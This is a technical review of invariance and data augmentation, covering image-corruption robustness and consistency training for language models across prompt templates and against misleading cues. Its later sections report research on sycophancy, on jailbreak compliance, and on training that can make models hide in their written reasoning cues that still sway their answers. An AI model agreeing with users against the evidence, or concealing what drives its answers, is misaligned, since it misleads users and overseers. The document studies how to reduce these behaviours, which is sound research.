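Mintun and colleagues define the distance from an augmentation scheme to a test corruption as the distance from the corruption's average f to the nearest f that the scheme produces. They use the nearest sample because a few training examples similar to the corruption are enough to lower the error on it. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until that noise had almost disappeared from the mixture.

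They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic transformations and tested them on 15 corruptions. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of them. The similarities are not always obvious from the names. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture protects against motion blur because the result looks blurred.

Augmentation methods may therefore do well on a benchmark because their augmentations happen to resemble its corruptions. To check, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept 10 that were unlike those in ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark. They adjusted the severity so that a network trained with only default augmentation did about equally well on both sets.

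| Added augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

On the new corruptions, the benefit of Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, fell from 8.8 points to 1.1. AugMix, which blends several transformed copies of a picture, kept more than half of its benefit. Five other robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions are probably not just harder.

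Broad augmentation schemes carried over better, and Mintun and colleagues found that adding dissimilar augmentations usually reduces accuracy only slightly. But breadth was not enough in the earlier experiment with eight distortions, even though the training set included a kind of noise that people find similar to the missing one. How similar two distortions look to people may therefore be a poor guide to how similarly a network treats them.

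### Small shifts in unusual pictures

Invariance can also fail for a change used in training. Image classifiers usually train on random crops, so they are as likely to see a picture as the same picture moved by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested whether this makes classifiers insensitive to such shifts. They moved 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel and counted how often the top prediction changed. For two versions of ResNet-50, it changed for 6% and 14% of pictures cropped as in training, and for 20% and 29% of smaller pictures on a black background.

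The failures were concentrated in unusual pictures. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each test picture was by comparing it with its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The top prediction almost never changed for the most typical pictures, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even with the crops used in training. Photographers tend to place their subjects in similar ways. For instance, almost all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet are centred close-ups of the face. A network can fit these pictures by learning that small shifts do not matter for close-ups, but not for a small dog in the corner of a room.

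The design of the networks contributes to the problem because many layers, to save computation, keep their output only at every second position. A detector that responds only when an ear is exactly at its centre may then find the ear at an even position and miss it at an odd one. This effect builds up over many layers, and in InceptionResNetV2 exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600. Classifiers attached to early layers changed their answer less than 5% of the time after a one-pixel shift, but those attached to deeper layers changed it more often. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes a similar pattern for noise and fog, with robust features becoming scarcer in deeper layers.

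Azulay and Weiss built a small network that kept every position. It was completely insensitive to shifts in any picture and about as accurate as a similar network that skipped positions. Keeping every position takes too much computation to be practical for large images. Extra augmentation took less computation but mainly helped with pictures altered in the same way as those in training.

*Suppress and Diversify*, a more recent paper, still calls augmentation a dominant approach to corrupted images and credits it with consistent gains. It also proposes strengthening the least robust parts of a network.

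### Discarding what the task needs

Making a representation invariant to a change makes information about that change harder to recover. This is useful if the final task doesn't need the information, but contrastive learning usually takes place before anyone has chosen that task. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao et al., 2020) gives the example of telling red cars from yellow ones, which is difficult with features that ignore colour.

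They measured the effect with MoCo, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, on 100 ImageNet categories. They trained it with and without rotated copies, froze the features, and fitted two linear classifiers. One recognized the object, and the other identified which of four rotations the image had, a task where random guessing is 25% accurate.

| Training | Rotation accuracy | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
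| MoCo | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with rotated copies | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| LooC with rotated copies | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Adding rotated copies to MoCo's training removed about half of its above-chance accuracy at predicting rotation and did not improve object recognition. Chen and colleagues found a larger loss in SimCLR's projection head, g, when they trained with rotation. A classifier could predict the rotation with 67.6% accuracy from the head's input, φ(x), but with only 25.6% accuracy from its output, g(φ(x)). This helps explain why discarding g improves results.

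Xiao and colleagues' remedy, LooC, attaches several heads to one shared representation. One head is trained to be invariant to all the augmentations, while each of the others is trained to remain sensitive to one of them. The rotation head, for example, treats two copies of an image with different rotations as non-matches. The shared representation therefore has to keep all the information the heads use. On a set of 1,010 species, LooC scored 41.7%, against 39.5% for MoCo with the same augmentations.

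Whether an invariance helps depends on the task. LooC with rotation was more accurate than MoCo without rotation on objects photographed from unusual angles (34.2% versus 29.2%), but less accurate on corrupted pictures (42.7% versus 48.2%). In experiments with artificial pictures, *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found that having the invariances a new task required mattered more than the number of training examples, the network design or the overlap in categories.

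The developer must also avoid changes that alter the correct answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, warns that augmentations for contrastive learning must preserve the meaning of the concepts. Slightly rotating a handwritten digit is safe, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9.

### When a 3 becomes a 5

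A model is excessively invariant when it is insensitive to a difference in the input that should change its answer. This can happen without augmentation. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2018) built an image classifier that can also run backwards, from features to pictures. Its features consist of 1,000 class scores and a remainder that is not used for classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network backwards. The new picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

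Jacobsen and colleagues blame the ordinary training loss, which does not reward a network for using more evidence than it needs. In one test, they added a single pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position revealed the answer. A standard network made no errors in training, but it got 73.8% of the digits wrong when they removed the pixel, because it had come to rely on the pixel and ignore the digits themselves.

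Training for robustness can make the problem worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that people read as a 5 after 20 pixels change. Suppose a developer wants the network's answer to stay the same whenever at most k pixels change, and changing 30 scattered pixels would leave this digit a 3. If k is 20 or more, the network must call the 5 a 3, but a smaller k does not protect it against the 30-pixel change. No value of k is right, because the number of changed pixels does not measure the change in meaning. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that measures it is as hard as solving the classification task.

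They automatically edited 100 digits in this way and asked 40 people to label a mix of edited and unedited digits. For 55 of the 100, at least 70% of the people who saw the edited digit agreed on a new label. On edits that changed the human answer, an ordinary network matched people's labels 80% of the time, while two networks built to withstand pixel changes did so only 27% and 38% of the time. All three were 99% accurate on unedited digits, so a normal test would not have revealed the difference.

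Another network was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test digits, to give the same answer if no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network's labels matched people's on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but the guarantee also covered changes that turned one digit into another.

These networks learned to resist worst-case pixel changes, which is harder than what ordinary augmentation requires. Augmenting their training data with small, harmless rotations and shifts of the digits made them agree with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

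### Gains and losses by class

An augmentation may be harmless for one class and damaging for another. Xiao and colleagues point out that a rotated flower can look much like the original, whereas a rotated car does not. Ignoring colour seems to help models recognise broad groups of animals but can make them worse at recognising particular birds and flowers.

*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports that Balestriero and colleagues (2022) found such differences between classes on ImageNet with cropping and colour changes, two of the most common augmentations. Average accuracy can hide these differences. If nine equally common classes gain 3 points each and a tenth loses 12, the average still rises by 1.5. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) therefore measures the range of accuracy across classes, with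 and without augmentation. It also proposes a training method, set up as a two-player game, that limits how much augmentation widens this range.

Rare classes may also miss out on the benefits of invariance. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found that networks poorly transfer what they learn from common classes to rare ones, even for changes such as lighting that affect pictures of every class in much the same way. Networks were much less invariant on classes with few examples, even when training showed every class equally often. One likely reason is that repeating the same few pictures adds no new lighting conditions. Zhou and colleagues instead trained a generative model to learn the changes from the data and apply them to rare classes, which improved results on several unbalanced datasets.

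### Predictions for prompts

Training a language model on reformatted prompts should protect it against similar format changes, but less against paraphrases, typos or a moved instruction. Mintun and colleagues' results suggest training on a few examples of each of many kinds of change rather than many examples of one kind. They also suggest testing on kinds of change that were left out of training entirely. A new template made from headings and separators the model saw in training would be too easy a test.

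Even a familiar change of format could cause errors on unfamiliar questions. A model that learned to ignore layout on school science questions might still be sensitive to it on legal ones, just as image classifiers were sensitive to one-pixel shifts in unusual pictures. A network's design can guarantee invariance to shifts because a shift is an exact operation. Paraphrasing is not exactly defined, so a network's design cannot guarantee invariance to wording in the same way.

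The example of the 3 and the 5 has a close parallel in language. "Which of these animals can fly?" and "Which of these animals cannot fly?" are almost identical but have different answers, while a good paraphrase may replace nearly every word and keep the answer. A limit on the number of changed words therefore cannot separate edits that preserve the answer from edits that change it. A model trained to give the same answer to all similar-looking prompts could learn to ignore "not" or "only", and its accuracy on ordinary questions might not reveal this. Language models already show some excessive invariance.

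Automatic paraphrasing carries the same risk if it sometimes drops such words. Xie and colleagues note that translating a text into another language and back gives little control over which words are kept. For topic classification, they used a method that replaces only words with little information about the topic. That method would be dangerous for prompts because it scores words partly by rarity, so common words like "not" and "only" could be replaced.

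Contrastive learning would not necessarily help. If the non-matches are random prompts on other subjects, a model can tell them apart by topic without learning to detect a "not", much as a network can match image crops by colour. Better non-matches would be prompts that differ in one important word and have different answers. Tramèr and colleagues mention a similar approach for text, in which people make the fewest edits that change a document's meaning.

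The effects should also vary between tasks. Removing capital letters is harmless in arithmetic but makes people's names harder to find. Paraphrasing a passage rarely changes its topic but can change its tone, which matters when the task is to judge whether the writer sounds angry. Training on a mixture of tasks could therefore raise average accuracy while lowering it on some tasks. Tasks with few training examples would probably gain the least robustness, even if the developer repeated those examples more often.

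## Training language models to agree across prompt templates

When a model gives different answers to the same question in different templates, at least one answer must be wrong, and a developer can detect this without knowing which. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses such disagreements to train the model. Like the consistency losses in vision, the method aims for pairwise invariance of the output, but across templates instead of altered pictures. It uses the model's most frequent answer as the training target, in place of a known correct answer.

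### A vote among five templates

Suppose that a yes/no question appears in five templates. The probabilities below are hypothetical, and "no" gets whatever "yes" does not.

| Template | Probability of "yes" | Answer | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Yes | Confident majority |
| 2 | 0.85 | Yes | Confident majority |
| 3 | 0.60 | Yes | Moves towards 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 0.40 | No | Moves towards 1 and 2 |
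| 5 | 0.20 | No | Moves towards 1 and 2 |

Training on this question goes as follows:

1. Take a vote. "Yes" wins by three to two and becomes the pseudo-label, which stands in for the correct answer. If no answer had more than half the votes, training would skip the question.
2. Raise the probability of the pseudo-label in all five templates. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability of "yes"), which is 0.65 here.
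3. Find the most confident members of the majority. Confidence is the gap in log-probability between "yes" and its closest rival. If the developer caps this group at two, it consists of templates 1 and 2, whose average probability of "yes" is 0.90.
4. Pull the other three templates towards that average, including template 3, which voted "yes" but was unsure.
5. Pull the confident templates towards each other.

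Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) log [q(a)/p(a)], summing over the possible answers a

The divergence is 0.31 for template 3, 0.75 for template 4 and 1.36 for template 5, where q is the template's own distribution and p is the confident average. The weight on this term grows with the gap between the two groups' log-probabilities of "yes". Step 5 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of each distribution from their common mean. It is only 0.014 here because templates 1 and 2 almost agree. If all five templates had confidently answered "yes", training would skip step 4 and apply step 5 to all of them.

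Hejabi and colleagues call steps 3 to 5 "representation alignment", but the distributions in these steps are the model's output probabilities, not its internal features φ(x). Two templates could produce the same probabilities from quite different features.

Swarm distillation, an earlier method from *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022), repeatedly picks two templates at random and trains the model to reproduce its prediction on the first when given the second, without taking a vote. Hejabi and colleagues prove that this pulls the predictions on every template towards the average across all of them, which is 0.60 in the example. The model would then answer "yes" on all five templates, but only by a small margin. Flip-Flop Consistency has a target of 0.90 instead because it leaves out the templates on which the model is unsure or disagrees with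 the majority.

The alignment steps may have a weakness when templates use different words for the same answer. Zhou and colleagues give the example of sentiment templates in which the options are "Positive" and "Negative" or "Good" and "Bad". The pseudo-label causes no difficulty, because it is converted to each template's own wording. But steps 4 and 5 compare probabilities over the model's whole vocabulary. As written, the formulas would push the model towards "Positive" on a template where the answer should be "Good", counteracting step 2.

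### Most of the gain comes from the pseudo-labels

In the main experiments, Hejabi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, separately on 11 classification datasets. The tasks were natural language inference, choosing the best continuation of a text, identifying what a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Each dataset had 4 to 15 human-written templates from the Public Pool of Prompts.

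They measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen templates give the same answer. If n_c of the V templates choose answer c, the agreement on a question is:

Σ n_c (n_c − 1) / [V(V − 1)]

A three-to-two split gives (6 + 2)/20, or 40%, and a four-to-one split gives 60%. The performance measure is F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The table shows average changes from the original model, in points.

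| Training | Agreement | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Pseudo-labels only (steps 1 and 2) | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency (all steps) | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

Pseudo-labels alone account for 8.36 of the 8.94 F1 points gained and give slightly more agreement than the full method. The alignment terms, which are meant to make templates agree, therefore did not increase agreement on average. They raised it on five datasets and lowered it on the other six. The largest increase was on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, where agreement rose from 72.4% to 77.0%. Most of the extra 0.58 F1 points came from three datasets, and differences of this size are hard to tell from chance without repeated runs.

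The gains also varied widely between datasets. F1 on HellaSwag rose from 35.4 to 70.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total improvement. F1 on the other ten datasets rose by an average of 6.3 points.

The training loss doesn't use correct answers, but Hejabi and colleagues used them to decide when to stop training. They kept the version of each model with the highest F1 on a labelled validation set of up to 1,000 questions. A developer without labels would need another stopping rule and might get worse results.

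Swarm distillation did much better in its original tests. Zhou and colleagues applied it to T0, a model trained on many tasks written as prompts, and combined the predictions from all the templates. Accuracy rose on 9 of the 11 datasets, most of all on RTE, a test of natural language inference, where it went from 64.6% to 75.2%. When T0 learned from each template's predictions only for that same template, accuracy on RTE was 64.9%, so the gain came from the exchange between templates. Hejabi and colleagues may have got different results because they used Qwen2.5, a much newer model than T0, or because Zhou and colleagues averaged predictions over templates, which can hide disagreement between templates.

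### New datasets and unseen templates

To test whether these gains came only from learning to answer one kind of question in a few familiar layouts, Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on each of the others. F1 rose on 74 of the 80 pairs of datasets, agreement rose on 64, and variation across templates fell on 66. The eight trained models gained an average of 7.6 F1 points on the other datasets, compared with 12.5 on the ones they were trained on.

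These figures are strong evidence that the training carries over, with two qualifications. Hejabi and colleagues did not train on the three datasets with the weakest results, so the 80 pairs leave out the cases where the majority answer was least reliable. Also, six of the pairs are between versions of ANLI, a natural language inference test with three levels of difficulty.

More training data did not reliably produce larger gains on other datasets. Training on COPA, which has 300 training questions about causes and effects, produced the largest average gain on other datasets, at 11.8 F1 points. Training on 10,000 HellaSwag questions produced the smallest, at 2.8 points, even though HellaSwag had the largest gain on its own test. Much of what carries over may therefore be a general skill that a model can learn from a few hundred examples, such as choosing among the answers in a prompt. The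 experiment does not separate this from learning to ignore the template.

In another experiment, Hejabi and colleagues held out templates instead of datasets. For each version of ANLI, which has 15 templates, they trained on the first 5 or 10 and tested on the last 5. For RTE, they trained on 5 templates and tested on the other 5. Performance and agreement improved on the unseen templates, and training on more templates generally helped, except on the third version of ANLI, where results were slightly worse after training on 10. They report that the results improved again with 15, but a model trained on all 15 has already seen the test templates.

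The held-out templates are fairly similar to the training ones. They come from the same collection, are for the same dataset and ask for the same judgement in different words. Hejabi and colleagues held out the last templates on the list rather than the most unusual ones. The experiments do not cover typos, adversarial edits, other languages or heavy formatting noise. A harder test, suggested by research on image corruptions, would leave whole kinds of change out of training. The results show that a model can learn to handle a new template of a familiar kind, but they give little evidence about unfamiliar kinds.

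### When the majority is wrong

A model can give the same answer to every template and still be wrong. If the right answer in the example is "no", the model's answers to templates 4 and 5 are right before training, and successful training makes all five answers wrong. The loss falls exactly as it would if "yes" were right, so the mistake cannot be detected from the loss.

If training succeeds completely, every template ends up with the accuracy of the vote. Suppose each of five templates has a 70% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 84% of the time. If each template has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time, so training on the vote makes the model worse. In practice, errors are rarely independent, because all the templates use the same model. When the templates fail on mostly the same questions, the vote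 is hardly more accurate than a single template. Like a spurious invariance, an error that all the templates share does not show up in a comparison between them.

The results on four of Hejabi and colleagues' datasets show the limits of the vote:

| Dataset | Agreement before and after | Mean F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CB (inference) | 46.7% and 50.3% | 31.7 and 31.8 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 74.3% and 75.2% | 42.4 and 41.7 |
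| WiC (word senses) | 85.0% and 87.0% | 11.5 and 10.0 |
| ANLI, third version | 52.8% and 68.7% | 31.0 and 35.8 |

On the first three datasets, agreement rose slightly while F1 stayed almost the same or fell. Hejabi and colleagues attribute this to unreliable majority answers, since the original model was weak on these datasets and its scores varied greatly between templates. Swarm distillation, the weaker method overall, raised F1 on all three by 2.6 to 3.7 points.

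F1 improved on the third version of ANLI, but agreement improved much more. Two templates cannot both be right more often than the average template is, so if accuracy is close to F1, pairs of templates agreed on a wrong answer at least 22% of the time before training and at least 33% afterwards. Some of the new agreement would then be on wrong answers.

The figures for WiC show another problem with raw agreement. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a random 8% of prompts and "no" to the rest, regardless of the question. Its answers under two templates would still agree 85% of the time, because 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.85. If half the correct answers were "yes", the model's F1 would be about 14. These numbers are close to those of the original model on WiC, so its high agreement may mean only that it strongly favoured one answer.

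Zhou and colleagues instead used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected from how often the model gives each answer, then:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A model that says "yes" at random scores 0, and one that answers each question the same way under every template scores 1, unless it gives the same answer to every question. Hejabi and colleagues avoided kappa because it can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others.

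Kappa corrects for chance agreement but still counts shared errors as agreement. When Zhou and colleagues trained T0 on WSC, kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.46 while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. The templates agreed more, but more often on wrong answers. The opposite happened on the first version of ANLI, where kappa fell from 0.22 to 0.15 while accuracy rose from 34.6% to 38.4%.

A model can achieve perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every question. Consistency training in vision usually prevents this by including labelled examples, but swarm distillation has none. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted all of T0's weights without stopping early, accuracy on CB fell from 46.4% to 8.9%, and the model collapsed to a single answer on almost all the datasets. They therefore trained only a small set of added weights and kept the version of the model from just before kappa began a steady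 decline. With both precautions, accuracy on CB was 47.6%. The same stopping rule caused the loss on WSC, where an earlier version of the model had been more accurate than the original T0.

### Consistency training with correct answers

No vote is needed when the training data are labelled. In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to interpret requests to a voice assistant. For "wake me up at five am this week", the model had to name the intent, setting an alarm, and label details such as the time and date, which are called slots. They also used versions of the requests altered with synonyms, paraphrases or words that sound alike, such as "give mi moore lite" for "give me more lite".

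The training loss combines cross-entropy on the original request, cross-entropy on the altered copy, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions for the two. Altering the requests lowers performance, and Qiang and colleagues measured how much of that drop each kind of training recovered. The table shows their results averaged over the three kinds of alteration. The models in every row also received ordinary training on the original requests.

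| Addition to ordinary training | Intent | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence term only | 9% | 15% |
| Altered copies only | 46% | 49% |
| Roughly ten times as many altered copies | 58% | 59% |
| Altered copies and divergence term | 59% | 69% |

The divergence term recovered little by itself. One possible reason is that the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69, however much two predictions disagree, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. When combined with training on the altered copies, the divergence term recovered another 13 points for intent and 20 for slots, a much clearer benefit than the alignment terms gave in Flip-Flop Consistency. For intent, adding the term helped about as much as using ten times as many copies. But the test requests contained the same three kinds of alteration as the training requests, and Qiang and colleagues tuned the weights of the three parts of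 the loss for each dataset. A later comparison on 52 tasks tests a Jensen–Shannon loss independently.

*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies a loss similar to SimCLR's to the model's internal features for the last word in each example. A matching pair is one question with two wordings of the instruction. The non-matches combine the same instruction with other questions that have different answers. Yan and colleagues found that non-matches from other tasks helped little because the model already represented different tasks differently. This fits the concern that a model could separate unrelated prompts by topic alone.

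In one study, researchers trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with a contrastive loss to make its features more alike across paraphrased instructions. They report that on familiar tasks with new instructions, accuracy was 2.5 points higher on average than after ordinary training on the same data. Although training used only paraphrased instructions, the gain was 4.4 points on instructions with substituted words and 1.5 on paraphrases. This is better evidence of transfer than a held-out template, because word substitutions were a new kind of change. However, the ordinary model also had more room to improve on word substitutions, where its accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 67.9% on paraphrases. Giving the contrastive loss too much weight sharply reduced accuracy, so making features more alike helps only up to a point.

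Fu and Barez's method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, alters a model's features during training. It needs correct responses but no reworded prompts. It improved results on the worst paraphrases by 0.5 to 4 percentage points, but the test had only 100 requests, so one changed verdict could move the result by one point.

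## Training language models to ignore misleading cues

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C and adds, "I believe the answer is B." Language models often answer B, even when they would have answered C without the remark. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. The remark is a cue, text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. Developers can reduce its effect by pairing a clean prompt, which has no cue, with a cued version of the same prompt, and training the model to treat the cued prompt like the clean one.

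These pairs differ from the template pairs in the previous section because a cue adds a claim about the answer, and the claim may be true. The model should ignore the claim only if it contains no useful information.

### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT):

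1. Give the model the clean prompt and record its reply.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded reply to the cued prompt.

The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Because the suggested option is random, some cues point to the correct answer. This is deliberate, since a model trained only on wrong cues could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests.

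Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such examples, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when a cue named it. For suggested answers, the kind of cue used in training, the difference fell from 23 to 3 percentage points on new tasks. It was 16 points for a control model fine-tuned on its own replies to clean prompts. On eight other kinds of bias, such as worked examples with wrong answers, the average difference fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control.

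Training the model to ignore a user's suggestion did not make it less sensitive to paraphrasing. Chua and colleagues gave it 600 questions in ten wordings each and used entropy to measure how much its answers varied, with 0 bits meaning that every wording got the same answer. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control training.

### Matching the internal activations

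Activation consistency training (ACT) applies the same idea inside the model. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare the activations, which are the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of one). Let h(l, t) be the activations at layer l and token t during training, and h₀(l, t) those of the model before training. The loss is:

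average over l and t of ‖h(l, t) on the cued prompt − h₀(l, t) on the clean prompt‖²

The clean activations stay fixed, so training moves the cued ones towards them and not the other way round.

The average covers only the longest ending that the two prompts share. The cue's tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt, and training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues tried to match every position. Tokens before the cue need no correction, because in these models a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. The shared ending includes the whole question if the cue comes before it, but may contain only a closing instruction if the cue comes after the options, which leaves ACT far fewer tokens to match.

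Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked that matching activations could help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on cued prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting just one layer raised the figure only to 65%.

The table shows their training results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Resistance is the share of questions on which the model did not choose the wrong answer the user suggested, and accuracy is the share it answered correctly without suggestions.

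| Model | Resistance: original | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: original | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

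Both methods raised resistance by roughly 10 to 15 points on the Gemma models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already fairly resistant, gained 3.2 points from BCT and almost nothing from ACT. Both methods also made models less likely to comply with disguised harmful requests, and BCT reduced compliance more.

### Attention weights and answer rates

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, train models to keep their attention weights similar when a cue is added to the prompt. An attention head gathers information from earlier tokens, giving each a weight so that the weights sum to 1. Attention consistency training (AttCT) penalizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each head's weights on the clean and cued prompts, over the text that both share. On average across five models, AttCT reduced the effect of a suggested answer on new questions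 to about 2% of its original size.

Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) addresses a side effect of BCT. A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that a cue influenced its answer. BCT trains the model to reproduce a reply that never mentions the cue, so the model may stop mentioning cues that still affect its answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 20B. BCT substantially reduced the share of replies that mentioned the cue among questions where the cue changed the answer.

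RMCT instead uses reinforcement learning and rewards only the choice of answer. The model writes 128 replies to each version of a question. Let p be the share of replies to the cued prompt that give the cued answer, and p_ref the share for the clean prompt. Each reply to the cued prompt then earns the reward:

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

T is 1 if the reply gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. If p is 0.40 and p_ref is 0.05, a reply with the cued answer gets a reward of −0.21 and any other reply gets +0.14. The reward is zero when the rates p and p_ref are equal, and it does not depend on whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

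RMCT reduced switching less than BCT did on the trained cue. On five other kinds of cue, the methods did equally well with Llama, and RMCT did better with GPT OSS. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any other cue, though it did reduce mentions of the trained cue in GPT OSS. It used only 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but required far more computation per question.

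### Correct cues lose their influence too

The original tests of all four methods used only wrong cues, so a model could pass by ignoring every suggestion, including correct ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested for this by training Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with each method on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. The training cues were suggested answers placed before the question, and the models replied with a single letter and no written reasoning. The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored were correct.

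All four methods reduced the effect of wrong cues of the kind used in training. The first two columns of numbers show how often a wrong cue changed the model's answer from the correct one to the cued one.

| Model and training | Trained cue | Five other kinds of cue | Accuracy without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0% | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| Gemma, BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Gemma, ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 46.8% |
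| Gemma, AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 44.4% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 45.8% |
| Llama, original | 55.5% | 42.1% | 55.1% |
| Llama, BCT | 35.0% | 42.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama, ACT | 23.6% | 32.6% | 54.8% |
| Llama, AttCT | 27.4% | 34.8% | 54.0% |
| Llama, RMCT | 4.2% | 18.8% | 59.0% |

Gupta and colleagues compared correct and wrong cues on questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue both before and after training. They placed a cue before the options, pointing to either the correct answer or a different wrong one. BCT reduced the rate at which Gemma followed correct cues from 62% to 6%, and wrong cues from 57% to 5%. ACT reduced Llama's rates from 66% to 18% for correct cues and from 57% to 15% for wrong ones. Across all the methods and both models, the drop for correct cues ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues.

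A second comparison covers cues in every part of the prompt. It takes the drop in how often the model follows correct cues, on questions it gets wrong without a cue, and divides it by the drop in how often it follows wrong cues, on questions it gets right without one. A ratio of 0 would mean that correct cues kept all their influence, and Gupta and colleagues set 0.5 as the upper limit for calling a method selective. The ratios were 1.10 to 1.32 on Gemma and 1.24 to 1.36 on Llama, except for BCT on Llama, at 3.55. That ratio is so high mainly because BCT reduced the following of wrong cues by only 4.1 points, compared with 14.6 for correct ones.

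Ratios above 1 somewhat overstate the difference, because the models followed correct cues more often before training. When each fall is divided by its starting rate, the ratios lie between 0.84 and 1.06, again apart from BCT on Llama. Two results were partial exceptions. In the same-question test, Gemma followed 11% of correct cues and 4% of wrong ones after RMCT, down from 61% and 56%. When cues came after the options, training had much less effect, and correct cues mostly lost less influence than wrong ones. With cues at the very end of the prompt, a few ratios fell below 0.5, such as 0.29 for ACT on Gemma.

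### Why the training discards both

A small calculation shows what a selective model would have to do. Suppose a question has two options, and the model by itself gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The user suggests B. If such users are right 80% of the time, whichever option is correct, Bayes' rule gives:

P(B | suggestion) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

The model should now answer B. If the users are right only 50% of the time, the same formula gives 0.30, and the suggestion should have no effect. Consistency training aims for 0.30 in both cases.

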